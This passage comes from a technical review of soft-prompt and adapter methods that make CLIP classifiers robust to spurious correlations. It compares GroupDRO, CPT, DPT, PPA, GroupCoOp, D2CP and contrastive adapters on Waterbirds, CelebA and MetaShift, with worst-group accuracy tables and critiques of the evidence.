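$$d(w)\cdot\nabla \ell_k \ge 0 \quad \text{for the group with the highest loss},$$
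$$d(w)\cdot\nabla \ell_k \ge d_{\text{ent}}\cdot\nabla \ell_k \quad \text{for every other group}.$$

The first condition prevents a small step from raising the highest loss. The second allows an easier group's loss to rise, but by no more than it would under a pure entropy step. Once the losses are nearly equal, CPT gives all the groups the same weight.

This is a linear program with one unknown per group, so it takes little time to solve. Because the objective is linear in $w$, maximizing it without the two conditions would put all the weight on a single group, though not necessarily the one with the highest loss. The conditions make CPT give weight to several groups at once.

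Before the other calculations, CPT multiplies the group losses by the entries of a control vector $c$. Evening out the products $c_k \ell_k$ makes each group's loss inversely proportional to $c_k$. The balanced version sets every entry to 1. With $c = (2, 1, 1, 1.5)$, in the order of the example above, the target loss for landbirds on land is half that for the two groups where bird and background conflict. This should raise average accuracy, which depends mostly on the common groups, but somewhat lower accuracy on the rare ones. Each choice of $c$ requires training a new prompt.

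### CLIP results on Waterbirds

The table compares GroupDRO with balanced CPT. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. "Last layers" means retraining the end of the image encoder instead of a prompt.

| Encoder | GroupDRO, prompt | CPT, prompt | GroupDRO, last layers | CPT, last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% (81.0%) | 79.8% (81.8%) | 73.7% (83.3%) | 82.8% (85.8%) |
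| ResNet-101 | 74.0% (86.3%) | 78.9% (83.1%) | 74.9% (88.5%) | 75.2% (87.7%) |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.5% (93.3%) | 89.2% (92.2%) | 88.5% (91.4%) | 89.4% (91.4%) |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 90.5% (95.8%) | 91.9% (95.6%) | 90.8% (94.1%) | 92.9% (94.0%) |

When both methods train a prompt, CPT's worst-group accuracy is 1.4 to 4.9 points higher than GroupDRO's. The smallest lead, with ViT-L/14, is a difference of nine pictures if waterbirds on land are the worst group for both methods. That lead alone would be weak evidence, but CPT also leads in all four last-layer comparisons, by 0.3 to 9.1 points. Phan and colleagues chose CPT's settings by a grid search, which may have favoured it somewhat, and they do not report how much these results vary between runs.

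Most of the gain in robustness comes from using group labels. With ViT-L/14, GroupDRO improves on ordinary training by 6.2 points, and CPT adds another 1.4. With ResNet-50, the gains are 12.1 and 3.1 points.

Training more of the model helps CPT in three of the four cases, by at most 3 points. The last layers of ResNet-50 have 14.8 million parameters, about 1,800 times as many as the prompt's 8,192. For ViT-L/14, the ratio is 64. GroupDRO's prompt beats its last-layer version on ResNet-50, but the two results probably come from different teams, because Phan and colleagues do not mark the last-layer GroupDRO results for ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 as their own. The likely source is *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023), which includes GroupDRO as a baseline for CLIP.

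The ResNet-50 prompts have a different weakness, which is low accuracy on pictures in which bird and background match. Pictures in which they conflict make up only 5% of the weighted average, so GroupDRO's average of 81.0% implies an accuracy of about 80–81% on the matching pictures, compared with more than 90% for zero-shot CLIP. The prompt has narrowed the gap between groups partly by getting worse at the easy pictures. This looks like a limit of the prompt rather than of the image embedding, because Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter reaches 82.5% in the worst group and 88.2% on average with the same encoder. The low accuracy on matching pictures also suggests that the prompt underfits the training data, so memorisation is unlikely to be its main problem.

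The control vector works roughly as intended. Changing it from equal entries to $(2, 1, 1, 1.5)$ raised the ViT-L/14 prompt's average accuracy from 95.6% to 97.0% and lowered its worst-group accuracy from 91.9% to 90.2%. Increasing an entry can overshoot, however. In a CelebA experiment with a model other than CLIP, doubling the entry for blond men raised their accuracy from 91.7% to 95.6%, but accuracy for non-blond men fell from 93.4% to 91.1%, making them the worst group.

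Wrong labels remove much of CPT's benefit. With 20% of the Waterbirds labels wrong, CPT reached 75.1% with ResNet-50, against 70.4% for an ordinary prompt. With 40% and 60% wrong, its lead was about 3 points, compared with 15 points on clean labels. One possible reason is that a wrong class label also puts an image in the wrong group. If the groups are based on the noisy labels, a 20% error rate puts about 700 landbirds in the same group as the roughly 45 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. The experiment doesn't include GroupDRO, so it doesn't test one of the arguments for CPT, that it is less affected by label noise than GroupDRO.

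Phan and colleagues did not test CLIP on CelebA, where ordinary prompt training does the most damage. Zhu and colleagues report GroupDRO results for CLIP on CelebA, though they may not have used a soft prompt. Worst-group accuracy is 84.1% with ResNet-50 and 88.3% with ViT-L/14, which is 49 and 62 points higher than with their CoOp prompts. The gains are 13 and 17 points on Waterbirds, and 8 and 2 points on MetaShift. This fits the prediction that GroupDRO should help least on MetaShift, because its rarest group is not very rare.

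### The headline results come from another model

Phan and colleagues' best-known results are worst-group accuracies of 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA. They used visual prompts (vectors trained inside an image encoder) in a Vision Transformer that is not CLIP, so these results are not evidence about CoOp-style prompts.

These results are not strong evidence for prompts of any kind, because Phan and colleagues did nearly as well, with 91.9% and 91.4%, when they applied the same balancing method to all the weights of an ordinary ResNet-50. Their comparison also understates how well GroupDRO can do. They list GroupDRO on ResNet-50 at 86.7% on Waterbirds and 86.3% on CelebA, but Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% and 88.9% after a wider search over settings.

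An ablation with the same kind of visual prompts suggests that simply weighting all groups equally may do nearly as well as full CPT. On the version of MetaShift whose test groups do not occur in training, worst-group accuracy was 65.0% with ordinary training, 74.7% with equal weights and 77.0% with full CPT, so equal weighting accounted for about four fifths of the gain. When a whole ResNet-50 was trained instead, it accounted for almost none of the gain, with 62.1% for ordinary training, 62.8% for equal weights and 76.9% for CPT. There is no such ablation for CLIP prompts, so it is unclear how much of CPT's advantage there depends on the entropy term.

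### Adversarial prompts and skewed rankings

Attribute labels can also serve a different goal. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, wanted searches such as "a photo of a smart person" to stop favouring one gender. They put two trained vectors in front of the query and left both of CLIP's encoders frozen. A small network, the adversary, receives an image's similarity to each of a set of such queries and tries to predict the person's gender. The prompt trains against it:

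$$\min_v \; -L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{itc}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's cross-entropy loss, which the prompt is trained to increase. $L_{\text{itc}}$ is CLIP's usual loss for matching images with captions, and it keeps the prompt from making the similarities meaningless. Training alternates between the adversary and the prompt every ten batches.

Berg and colleagues measured bias in the ranking of faces for each query. If a share $p_A$ of the top $k$ faces have attribute $A$ and the desired share is $p_A^{*}$, then

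$$\text{Skew}_A@k = \ln\frac{p_A}{p_A^{*}},$$

and MaxSkew is the largest value over the attributes. On FairFace, a dataset of faces, MaxSkew over the top 1,000 fell from 0.233 to 0.113. If the target is an even split, these values correspond to one gender taking 63% and 56% of the places. ImageNet accuracy changed by only about 1%. Without the matching loss, MaxSkew fell further, to 0.073, but success at finding the right photograph for a caption dropped from 85.9% to 64.2%. The prompt's small size was useful here. When Berg and colleagues trained the text encoder or larger parts of CLIP against the adversary, MaxSkew nearly tripled.

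Low skew does not imply high worst-group accuracy, because skew doesn't measure whether the images match the query. Even a random ranking has almost no skew. The CelebA test set has 2,480 blond women and 180 blond men, so a perfect search for blond people returns about 93% women, which gives a high MaxSkew of 0.62 when the target is an even split. Filling half of the top 1,000 places with men would require including at least 320 men who are not blond and leaving out at least 1,980 blond women. Berg and colleagues restricted the method to queries that should be unrelated to gender, where an even split is a more reasonable goal.

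The two measures diverged in a later test. In *BendVLM*, Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied Berg and colleagues' released model to hair-colour queries on CelebA. MaxSkew fell from 0.377 to 0.228, but worst-group AUC fell from 0.701 to 0.507. AUC is the probability that an image with the right hair colour ranks above one without it, so 0.507 is barely better than chance. Although AUC differs from accuracy, a ranking this poor could not support an accurate classifier for that group. The extra vectors may be partly responsible for the drop, since adding two untrained ones cut caption retrieval from 85.9% to 70.1%.

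Skew is also hard to interpret for images other than cropped faces. In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) ranked everyday photographs by word counts in their captions, with all gendered words removed. The team includes several of Berg's co-authors. This method has no built-in gender bias, yet its MaxSkew over the top 25 was 0.29, against 0.28 for CLIP. The captions still mention activities and places that are associated with one gender in that dataset.

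### What group labels cost

GroupDRO and CPT need an attribute label as well as a class label for every training image. This takes a lot of labeling when groups are rare. Annotators have to check about 86 training images in Waterbirds to find one waterbird on land, and about 117 in CelebA to find one blond man. Labels for gender or ethnicity are also sensitive, and assigning them forces people into fixed categories.

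This approach also requires knowing which attributes to label. A prompt balanced across backgrounds can still rely on lighting or image quality, and each additional binary attribute doubles the number of groups. However, Sagawa and colleagues found in supplementary experiments that GroupDRO could keep worst-group accuracy high even when the groups were imperfectly specified.

The validation images also need group labels, because Phan and colleagues choose the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on them. For Waterbirds, this requires 1,199 labelled images in addition to the 4,795 used for training. If they chose the ordinary prompts in the same way, the 12-point gain from GroupDRO on ResNet-50 comes from adding group labels to the training images when the validation images already have them.

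A smaller labelled set may be enough to train prompts. With their non-CLIP transformer, Phan and colleagues found that CPT trained on 20% of Waterbirds or 10% of CelebA beat GroupDRO trained on the full datasets. A fifth of Waterbirds is 959 images, about 11 of which show waterbirds on land. With CLIP's ResNet-50, CPT needed 75% of the images to beat the method from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, so the reduction in labelled data may be much smaller for soft prompts.

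## Training prompts when groups must be inferred

A soft prompt trained with guessed group labels can be almost as robust as one trained with true labels. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, Jiang and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.5% using background labels guessed by CLIP, compared with 87.1% using the true labels. Other methods get similar scores by treating the images a biased classifier gets wrong as the rare groups, or by learning to label the attribute from a smaller labelled set. These methods avoid labelling every training image, but most still use group labels somewhere, usually in the validation set.

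### Debiased Prompt Tuning

Debiased Prompt Tuning (DPT), a method by Jiang and colleagues, first uses CLIP to classify the background of each training image by comparing the image with two texts, one describing a bird in a forest and the other a bird on water. The inferred background and the known class together determine the image's group.

DPT then trains a shared CoOp prompt with a different weight for each group. Let $N_g$ be the number of images in inferred group $g$, and $\bar p_g$ the mean probability that the classifier gives to their true class. The weight of each image in the group is

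$$w_g \propto \frac{1}{N_g}\exp\big[\eta\,(1-\bar p_g)\big],$$

rescaled so that the weights in each class add up to 1. The factor $1/N_g$ removes the effect of group size, and the exponential favours difficult groups. If $\eta = 5$ and the two groups in a class have mean probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the harder group gets 82% of the class's weight. DPT recomputes the weights for every batch and mixes 30% of the new value with 70% of the old. Values of $\eta$ between 5 and 10 worked well.

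Unlike GroupDRO's weights, DPT's can't end up almost entirely on one group, because the rescaling always gives each class the same total.

Jiang and colleagues compared CLIP's labels with two alternatives. K-means sorts the images into clusters with similar embeddings. The other method treats the images that an ordinary classifier gets wrong as the rare groups. The table gives the accuracy of the labels in their worst group, and then the worst-group accuracy of the prompt trained with them, all for ViT-L/14:

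| Source of labels | Labels, Waterbirds | Labels, CelebA | Labels, MetaShift | Prompt, Waterbirds | Prompt, CelebA | Prompt, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 17.9% | 62.4% | 13.3% | 47.8% | 83.9% | 92.3% |
| Ordinary classifier's errors | 16.1% | 16.5% | 40.3% | 63.2% | 55.6% | 91.6% |
| CLIP | 72.0% | 97.1% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.1% | 88.3% | 92.3% |

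Training a prompt with inaccurate group labels can give worse results than training without group labels. With K-means labels, the prompt scores 47.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 58.4% for the same team's ordinary CoOp prompt.

CLIP's own group labels on Waterbirds are only 72.0% accurate for the worst group. The comparison seems to use the training images, because the scores of the other two labelling methods, for both ViT-L/14 and ResNet-50, all match whole numbers out of 56, the number of waterbirds on land in the training set. CLIP's score matches no whole number out of 56 or out of 184, the number of landbirds on water, so its worst group must be one of the two common ones. If that group is waterbirds on water, CLIP mislabelled 296 of them as waterbirds on land. If it is landbirds on land, CLIP mislabelled 979 of them as landbirds on water. In either case, at least 84% of the images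 CLIP assigned to one of the rare groups belong to a common group.

Surprisingly, the prompt loses only 0.6 points with labels like these. This may be because the prompt and the labels depend on the same image embeddings. If CLIP mistakes a lake for land, the lake does little to help the prompt recognise a waterbird, so the image may act much like a real exception during training.

Inferred labels also do about as well as true labels with other encoders. On Waterbirds, DPT scores 0.9 to 2.5 points lower than GroupDRO with true labels for three encoders and 0.8 to 10.2 points higher for three others. On CelebA, the two methods differ by at most 1.5 points.

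### Project-Probe-Aggregate

DPT works only if someone can name the spurious attribute and CLIP can recognise it. Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), from Zhu and colleagues, does not need the attribute to be named. It trains a classifier that is meant to rely on that attribute, and treats the examples the classifier gets wrong as the rare groups.

The first step, "project", removes the class information that CLIP's text encoder can identify. Let $Z$ be the matrix whose rows are the text embeddings of the classes. The projection

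$$\Pi = I - Z^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Z$$

deletes the part of an image embedding that lies along those text embeddings. A linear classifier with weights $B$ then predicts the class from what remains, with scores $s(x) = B\,\Pi f(x)$ and the loss

$$-\ln \frac{\exp(s_y(x) + \ln \pi_y)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k(x) + \ln \pi_k)},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the training set. The added logarithms account for class frequency. Without them, the classifier could make most of its errors on the rarer class, whatever the background.

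Zhu and colleagues justify the projection with a result about linear regression. Suppose a regression predicts the label from bird features and one scenery feature, and gives the scenery a weight of $\gamma$. After removing part of the bird features, the weight on scenery is

$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s \cdot r_o}{r_s \cdot r_s}.$$

Here $r_s$ is the part of the scenery feature that the remaining bird features can't predict, and $r_o$ is the part of the removed features' contribution that they can't predict. The weight rises if $r_s$ and $r_o$ are positively correlated, as we would expect when 95% of waterbirds are on water. It hardly changes if the remaining features still encode the bird well, because $r_o$ is then close to zero. With two classes, the projection removes only two of the 1,024 dimensions of a ResNet-50 embedding, so we can't tell from the theory alone whether it removes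 enough.

In practice it works fairly well. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, the biased classifier's errors included 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land, which made up 44% of its errors. JTT, an earlier method that uses an ordinary classifier's errors, found 44 of the 56, but they made up only 24% of the errors. Zero-shot CLIP's errors included 26 of them, or 16% of its errors.

The second step, "probe", trains a new classifier to predict groups instead of classes. Each class has two inferred groups, the images that the biased classifier got right and those it got wrong. If $h_g(x)$ is the score for group $g$, $\hat\pi_g$ is the group's share of the training set and $\hat g$ is the image's inferred group, the loss is

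$$-\ln \frac{\exp(h_{\hat g}(x) + \kappa \ln \hat\pi_{\hat g})}{\sum_g \exp(h_g(x) + \kappa \ln \hat\pi_g)}.$$

The logarithm puts rare groups at a disadvantage during training. With the true Waterbirds groups and $\kappa = 1$, the group of waterbirds on land would need a score 4.1 higher than the group of landbirds on land to be equally probable in training. The classifier omits the logarithm at test time, so rare groups keep the higher scores they needed in training.

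The third step, "aggregate", adds the weight vectors of the groups in each class to give one vector per class. This could help by cancelling the scenery. Suppose the vector for class $y$ and attribute $a$ is $y\,t + a\,q$, where $t$ encodes the bird and $q$ the scenery. The sum over both backgrounds is then $2y\,t$, which has no $q$ term. Training on groups, unlike writing a prompt by hand that names the background, can also move any scenery evoked by the word "waterbird" from $t$ into $q$, where it cancels too.

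Zhu and colleagues present the sum as the best possible rule for minimising the average of the group error rates, but the best rule adds up the ratios $P(g \mid x)/\pi_g$ within each class. These ratios are proportional to $\exp(h_g(x) - \ln \pi_g)$, and the proof mistakenly replaces the exponentials with their exponents. Suppose the ratios are 8 and 0.1 for the two waterbird groups, and 2 and 2 for the two landbird groups. The best rule answers "waterbird", since 8.1 is more than 4. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, which gives "landbird" because 0.8 is less than 4. The mistake does not affect the method's test scores, but the theorem does not explain them.

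Removing one part at a time gives a better idea of what matters. These are worst-group accuracies for a linear probe on ResNet-50:

| Version of the method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for group frequency | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
| No projection | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| Full method | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| True group labels | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

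The frequency correction contributes most, adding 30 points on Waterbirds and 62 on CelebA. The projection adds 21 points on CelebA but less than 3 on the other datasets. Replacing the inferred labels with true ones would add at most 2.5 points. In a separate test, worst-group accuracy stayed high as long as random values replaced fewer than 10% of the inferred labels.

### The same objective for a probe, a prompt and an adapter

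Zhu and colleagues also tested PPA with the linear probe replaced by either a soft prompt for each group or an adapter, keeping the inferred groups and the corrected loss. These tests are the most direct evidence on whether the training objective matters more than the part trained. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the gain over ordinary training of the same part in brackets. It omits the probe's gains because the results for ordinary training of the probe on Waterbirds and CelebA come from an earlier study.

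| Encoder | Trained part | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Linear probe | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| | Soft prompts | 83.0% (+21.3) | 90.0% (+55.0) | 89.0% (+13.6) |
| | Adapter | 78.2% (+16.8) | 91.5% (+30.9) | 87.7% (+3.1) |
| ViT-L/14 | Linear probe | 87.2% | 90.4% | 94.8% |
| | Soft prompts | 87.4% (+13.4) | 85.6% (+58.9) | 93.7% (+1.8) |
| | Adapter | 83.3% (+4.0) | 88.3% (+33.9) | 92.3% (+1.7) |

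On CelebA, the training objective matters more than the choice among the three parts. Changing the objective raises worst-group accuracy by 31 to 59 points, while the three parts differ by at most 4.8 points when trained with the corrected loss. An ordinary prompt's failure on most blond men therefore does not show that prompts are unsuited to the task.

The Waterbirds results with ResNet-50 also suggest that the objective matters more than the part trained, but less strongly. Changing the objective raises worst-group accuracy by 17 to 21 points, while the choice of which part to train changes it by at most 6. With ViT-L/14, the two matter about equally, since the corrected loss raises the adapter's accuracy by only 4 points and leaves it 4 points below the prompt. On MetaShift with ViT-L/14, both effects are too small to rank with so few test images.

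The adapter's low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds may partly reflect a different balance between groups. With both encoders, it has the lowest worst-group accuracy but the highest average accuracy (91.8% and 95.8%, against 87.6% and 94.1% for the prompts). Zhu and colleagues list one value of $\kappa$ per dataset, so the adapter may have needed a larger one to correct for group frequency as strongly as the prompts did.

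On CelebA with ViT-L/14, the prompts score below the probe by 4.8 points in worst-group accuracy and 2.7 points in average accuracy. The class names could be responsible, because the prompts must keep the words "non-blond hair", while the probe only starts from them. Those words seem to have worked poorly with this encoder even before training. If so, fixed class names can harm accuracy as well as protect it.

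Under PPA with ResNet-50, more flexible models score at most 0.7 points higher than the linear probe, which trains only 4,096 parameters. A network with two layers on top of the embedding scores 83.4% on Waterbirds, 90.4% on CelebA and 90.1% on MetaShift. Fine-tuning the full model gives 83.7%, 91.8% and 89.5%.

These comparisons have two limits. Each of the four groups has its own 16 prompt vectors (32,768 numbers in all for ResNet-50) instead of the usual shared CoOp prompt. Zhu and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so differences of a point or two may not be repeatable.

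### GroupCoOp: one prompt for each group

Kim and colleagues also give each group its own prompt. In their method, GroupCoOp, the input for group $g$ is

$$t_g = [v_1^g, \ldots, v_M^g, c_{y(g)}],$$

where $c_{y(g)}$ is the name of the group's class and $M = 4$. The two waterbird prompts therefore contain the same word but different vectors. Training minimises the cross-entropy for predicting the group, using batches with equal numbers from every group. At test time, the classifier finds the prompt most similar to the image and answers with its class.

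GroupCoOp infers group labels for the training images using a group-labelled validation set. Kim and colleagues split the validation images in two. They train a linear classifier for the attribute on one part, and use the other to choose the confidence threshold that most accurately separates correct predictions from wrong ones. Training images with confidence above the threshold get the predicted attribute, and the rest get a random one.

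With ResNet-50, GroupCoOp's worst-group accuracy using inferred group labels is 84.9% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, compared with 86.1% and 90.4% using true labels. Accuracy is much lower when the groups are defined by zero-shot CLIP's classification errors (63.9% and 56.7%) or by clustering within each class (65.1% and 73.1%). DPT also uses zero-shot CLIP, but to classify the background, which evidently works far better than using its errors in classifying the birds.

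Much of the benefit comes from predicting groups instead of classes. Kim and colleagues tested a classifier that averages the image embeddings in each class and assigns an image to the closest average. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.6% on Waterbirds and 6.1% on CelebA. The common group dominates each class average. With one average for each true group, and still no trained weights, the classifier reached 70.4% and 71.0%. Training an adapter to predict groups instead of classes raised its worst-group accuracy from 63.0% to 81.0% on Waterbirds and from 41.9% to 78.9% on CelebA.

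GroupCoOp provides a second comparison between prompts and probes. All the versions below see rare groups more often in training:

| What training changes | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe that predicts classes | 81.3% | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Linear probe that predicts groups | 84.7% | 90.0% | 75.3% |
| Soft prompts that predict groups | 84.9% | 90.3% | 76.0% |

Replacing the probe with prompts adds less than a point on each dataset, less than the variation between GroupCoOp's training runs. Together with the PPA results, this is good evidence that a prompt has little advantage over a probe when training corrects for the groups and data are plentiful.

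Prompts may have an advantage with less data. Kim and colleagues trained both versions on subsets of Waterbirds, with true group labels and the usual group proportions. At 5% of the data, the smallest group had three images.

| Share of training data | Linear probe | Soft prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64.2 ± 5.3% | 67.7 ± 0.9% |
| 25% | 73.2 ± 4.4% | 77.3 ± 1.8% |
| 50% | 77.0 ± 6.4% | 80.4 ± 3.1% |
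| 100% | 85.4 ± 3.0% | 86.1 ± 0.9% |

The prompts' scores vary less than the probe's at every size. Their means are also higher, but this advantage is less certain because the probe's results vary by about as much as the means differ. The frozen text encoder could explain the smaller variation, since it limits how much three unusual images can change a prompt.

GroupCoOp also works with more than one spurious attribute if the labels are available. In a version of CelebA with both gender and age as spurious attributes, each class has four groups. A linear probe reached 23.1% worst-group accuracy, and GroupCoOp with true labels reached 77.8%. The best fully trained ResNet-50 model in the comparison reached 77.9%.

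### Separating spurious features from useful ones

Other methods are designed to separate the spurious part of an image embedding from the useful part. In *Amend to Alignment*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue that prompt learning fails on unfamiliar data because it aligns the text with spurious image features. Their method, CoOPood, trains two small projection layers along with the prompt. One contrastive loss pulls the text embedding towards the features that should stay valid in new settings, and another pushes it away from the spurious ones.

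CoOPood seems to work poorly without group labels. In Kim and colleagues' ResNet-50 comparison, its worst-group accuracy without them is 60.3% on Waterbirds and 31.1% on CelebA, below that of their ordinary CoOp prompt on both datasets. Its average accuracy on CelebA is 78.1%, lower than the 85% or so that would come from always answering "not blond". With true group labels, its worst-group accuracy is 85.6% on Waterbirds and 72.2% on CelebA. The projection layers let CoOPood treat the two kinds of feature differently, but it still needs training data that distinguish them.

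Zhao and colleagues use an image generator to look for the spurious attribute. Their method, D2CP, trains a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct pictures from noise. An encoder summarises each picture as a set of "concept tokens" that guide the reconstruction, and different tokens should come to represent different properties, such as gender. A linear classifier then predicts the class from the tokens. For each class $c$, D2CP averages token $k$ over the most confidently classified images, which gives $\bar e_{c,k}$, and computes a score:

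$$r_{c,k} = \big|\,\bar e_{c,k} \cdot (B_{1,k} - B_{0,k})\,\big|,$$

where $B_{1,k}$ and $B_{0,k}$ are the classifier's weights on that token for the two classes. Tokens with high scores in both classes count as spurious, and a threshold on them gives every image an attribute label.

A high score shows only that a token helps predict the class, which is also true of a token that represents the bird. The method relies on spurious attributes being the easiest to learn. On CelebA, the inferred labels match the true gender for 98.7% of blond women in training but only 50.3% of blond men. About 70% of the blond people labelled as men are actually men.

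D2CP then trains two sets of prompts, one for the class and one for the attribute. If the columns of $Q_a$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the attribute classifier's weights, the class features $h$ become

$$\tilde h = (I - Q_a Q_a^{\top})\,h,$$

which removes everything the attribute classifier uses. A matching projection removes the class classifier's directions from the attribute features, so that the attribute classifier is less likely to pick up information about the bird. Both sides train with GroupDRO on the inferred groups, and on a second set of groups from another method called XRM.

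D2CP reaches worst-group accuracies of 90.8% on Waterbirds, 91.8% on CelebA and 82.2% on MetaShift. But its prompts go into the image encoder, not the text encoder, so these scores are only loosely relevant to CoOp. The separate contributions are also uneven:

| Version of the method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.0% | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| Diffusion labels | 85.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% |
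| Diffusion labels and projection | 83.3% | 88.7% | 71.8% |
| Diffusion and XRM labels | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| Diffusion and XRM labels, and projection | 90.8% | 91.8% | 82.2% |

With the diffusion labels alone, the projection helps on CelebA but hurts on the other two datasets. With the XRM groups added, it helps on all three. Inferring groups accounts for most of the gain over ordinary training, as it does in PPA.

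### Contrastive adapters as a rival

Contrastive adapters, from Zhang and Ré, are the main alternative to these prompts. The method takes an image that zero-shot CLIP gets wrong as an "anchor". Its positives are images of the same class that CLIP gets right, and its negatives are the most similar images from other classes. If $z$ stands for an embedding after the adapter, scaled to length 1, the loss for anchor $u$ with $P$ positives is

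$$-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \ln \frac{\exp(z_u \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\exp(z_u \cdot z_p/\tau) + \sum_m \exp(z_u \cdot z_m/\tau)},$$

where $p$ runs over the positives and $m$ over the negatives. This moves the anchor towards the rest of its class. Training adds the usual cross-entropy loss, with equal numbers of images that CLIP gets right and wrong in each batch.

The table compares worst-group accuracies for the methods that use CLIP's text encoder. None of them has true group labels for the training images.

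| Method | Trained part | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | Shared prompt | 81.2% | 90.0% | 86.5% | 88.4% |
| PPA | Prompt per group | 83.0% | 90.0% | 87.4% | 85.6% |
| PPA | Linear probe | 84.3% | 91.1% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| GroupCoOp | Prompt per group | 84.9% | 90.3% | 87.6% | 89.4% |
| CoOPood | Prompt and projections | 60.3% | 31.1% | 75.2% | not listed |
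| Contrastive adapter | Adapter | 83.7% | 90.0% | 86.9% | 84.6% |

On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, all the methods except CoOPood are hard to tell apart. Their scores span 1.1 points, which is less than one standard error. This is a difference of seven pictures if waterbirds on land are always the worst group. The contrastive adapter is clearly behind only on CelebA with ViT-L/14. When Kim and colleagues trained contrastive adapters themselves, the four scores were 0.7 to 1.6 points lower than in the original paper.

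Here too, the objective matters more than which part of the model is trained. In Zhang and Ré's experiments on CelebA, an ordinary adapter on ResNet-50 scores 36.1%. Choosing the training images as described above, without the contrastive loss, raises this to 84.5%, while the contrastive loss alone gives 51.4%. On Waterbirds, the contrastive loss alone scores higher (75.2%) than the choice of images alone (56.3%).

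The correction can lower accuracy when the groups are already balanced. On Living-17, the contrastive adapter scores 62.0% with ResNet-50, compared with 70.7% for an ordinary adapter. GroupCoOp, however, scores 76.0% on the same dataset, compared with 72.0% for CoOp, although CoOp's result varies by 6 points between runs.

### Group information from other sources

Zhu and colleagues mark PPA as needing no group labels "in train sets", and the qualification is important. Most of these methods use group labels for the *validation* images:

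| Method | Group information it uses |
|---|---|
| DPT | The attribute's name, in texts for CLIP |
| PPA | Validation labels, to choose the checkpoint and $\kappa$ |
| GroupCoOp | Validation labels, to train the attribute classifier and choose settings |
| D2CP | Validation labels, to choose the checkpoint |
| Contrastive adapter | Validation labels, to choose settings and the checkpoint |

In these experiments, all five methods depend on a person having identified the attribute in advance, because someone has to know what it is before labelling validation images with it. DPT needs the least labelling because it uses CLIP's predictions for both the training and validation images. Using true labels for both would add only 0.6 points on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14. But DPT can't correct for an attribute that nobody has thought of or that CLIP can't recognise.

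The validation labels are also more useful than their number suggests. Waterbirds has 133 waterbirds on land in its validation set and only 56 in its training set, so GroupCoOp's attribute classifier can learn from more labelled examples of the rarest group than GroupDRO gets in training. Kim and colleagues report that DFR, which retrains the last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 on group-balanced data, does better with the validation images than with the training images. Its accuracy rises from 90.2% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 80.7% to 88.3% on CelebA.

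The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of method. For PPA with ResNet-50, fixing $\kappa$ at its theoretical value of 1 instead of tuning it lowers worst-group accuracy by 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.0 on MetaShift, and leaves CelebA unchanged. D2CP is more sensitive, scoring from 84.5% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 67.0% to 82.2% on MetaShift depending on the number of prompt vectors. Zhao and colleagues use the best number for both datasets in their main results, and their lead on Waterbirds over the next-best method without training labels is only 0.9 points.

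In one test, on BAR, Zhu and colleagues could not use group labels to choose a checkpoint. BAR contains photographs of six actions, such as climbing and fishing. Each action has a typical setting in the training photographs and different settings in the test photographs. BAR has no validation set, so they used the last checkpoint. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 76.8% for PPA with a linear probe, 54.9% for an ordinary probe and 74.4% for zero-shot CLIP. With ViT-L/14, the figures were 91.5%, 89.0% and 81.7%.

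All six scores match whole numbers out of 82, the number of test images for throwing. PPA therefore beats the ordinary probe by 18 images with ResNet-50 but by only two with ViT-L/14, and it beats zero-shot CLIP by two images with ResNet-50. PPA can thus work without group labels for validation, but the evidence comes from one small dataset and a linear probe. Zhu and colleagues did not run the same test with a soft prompt.
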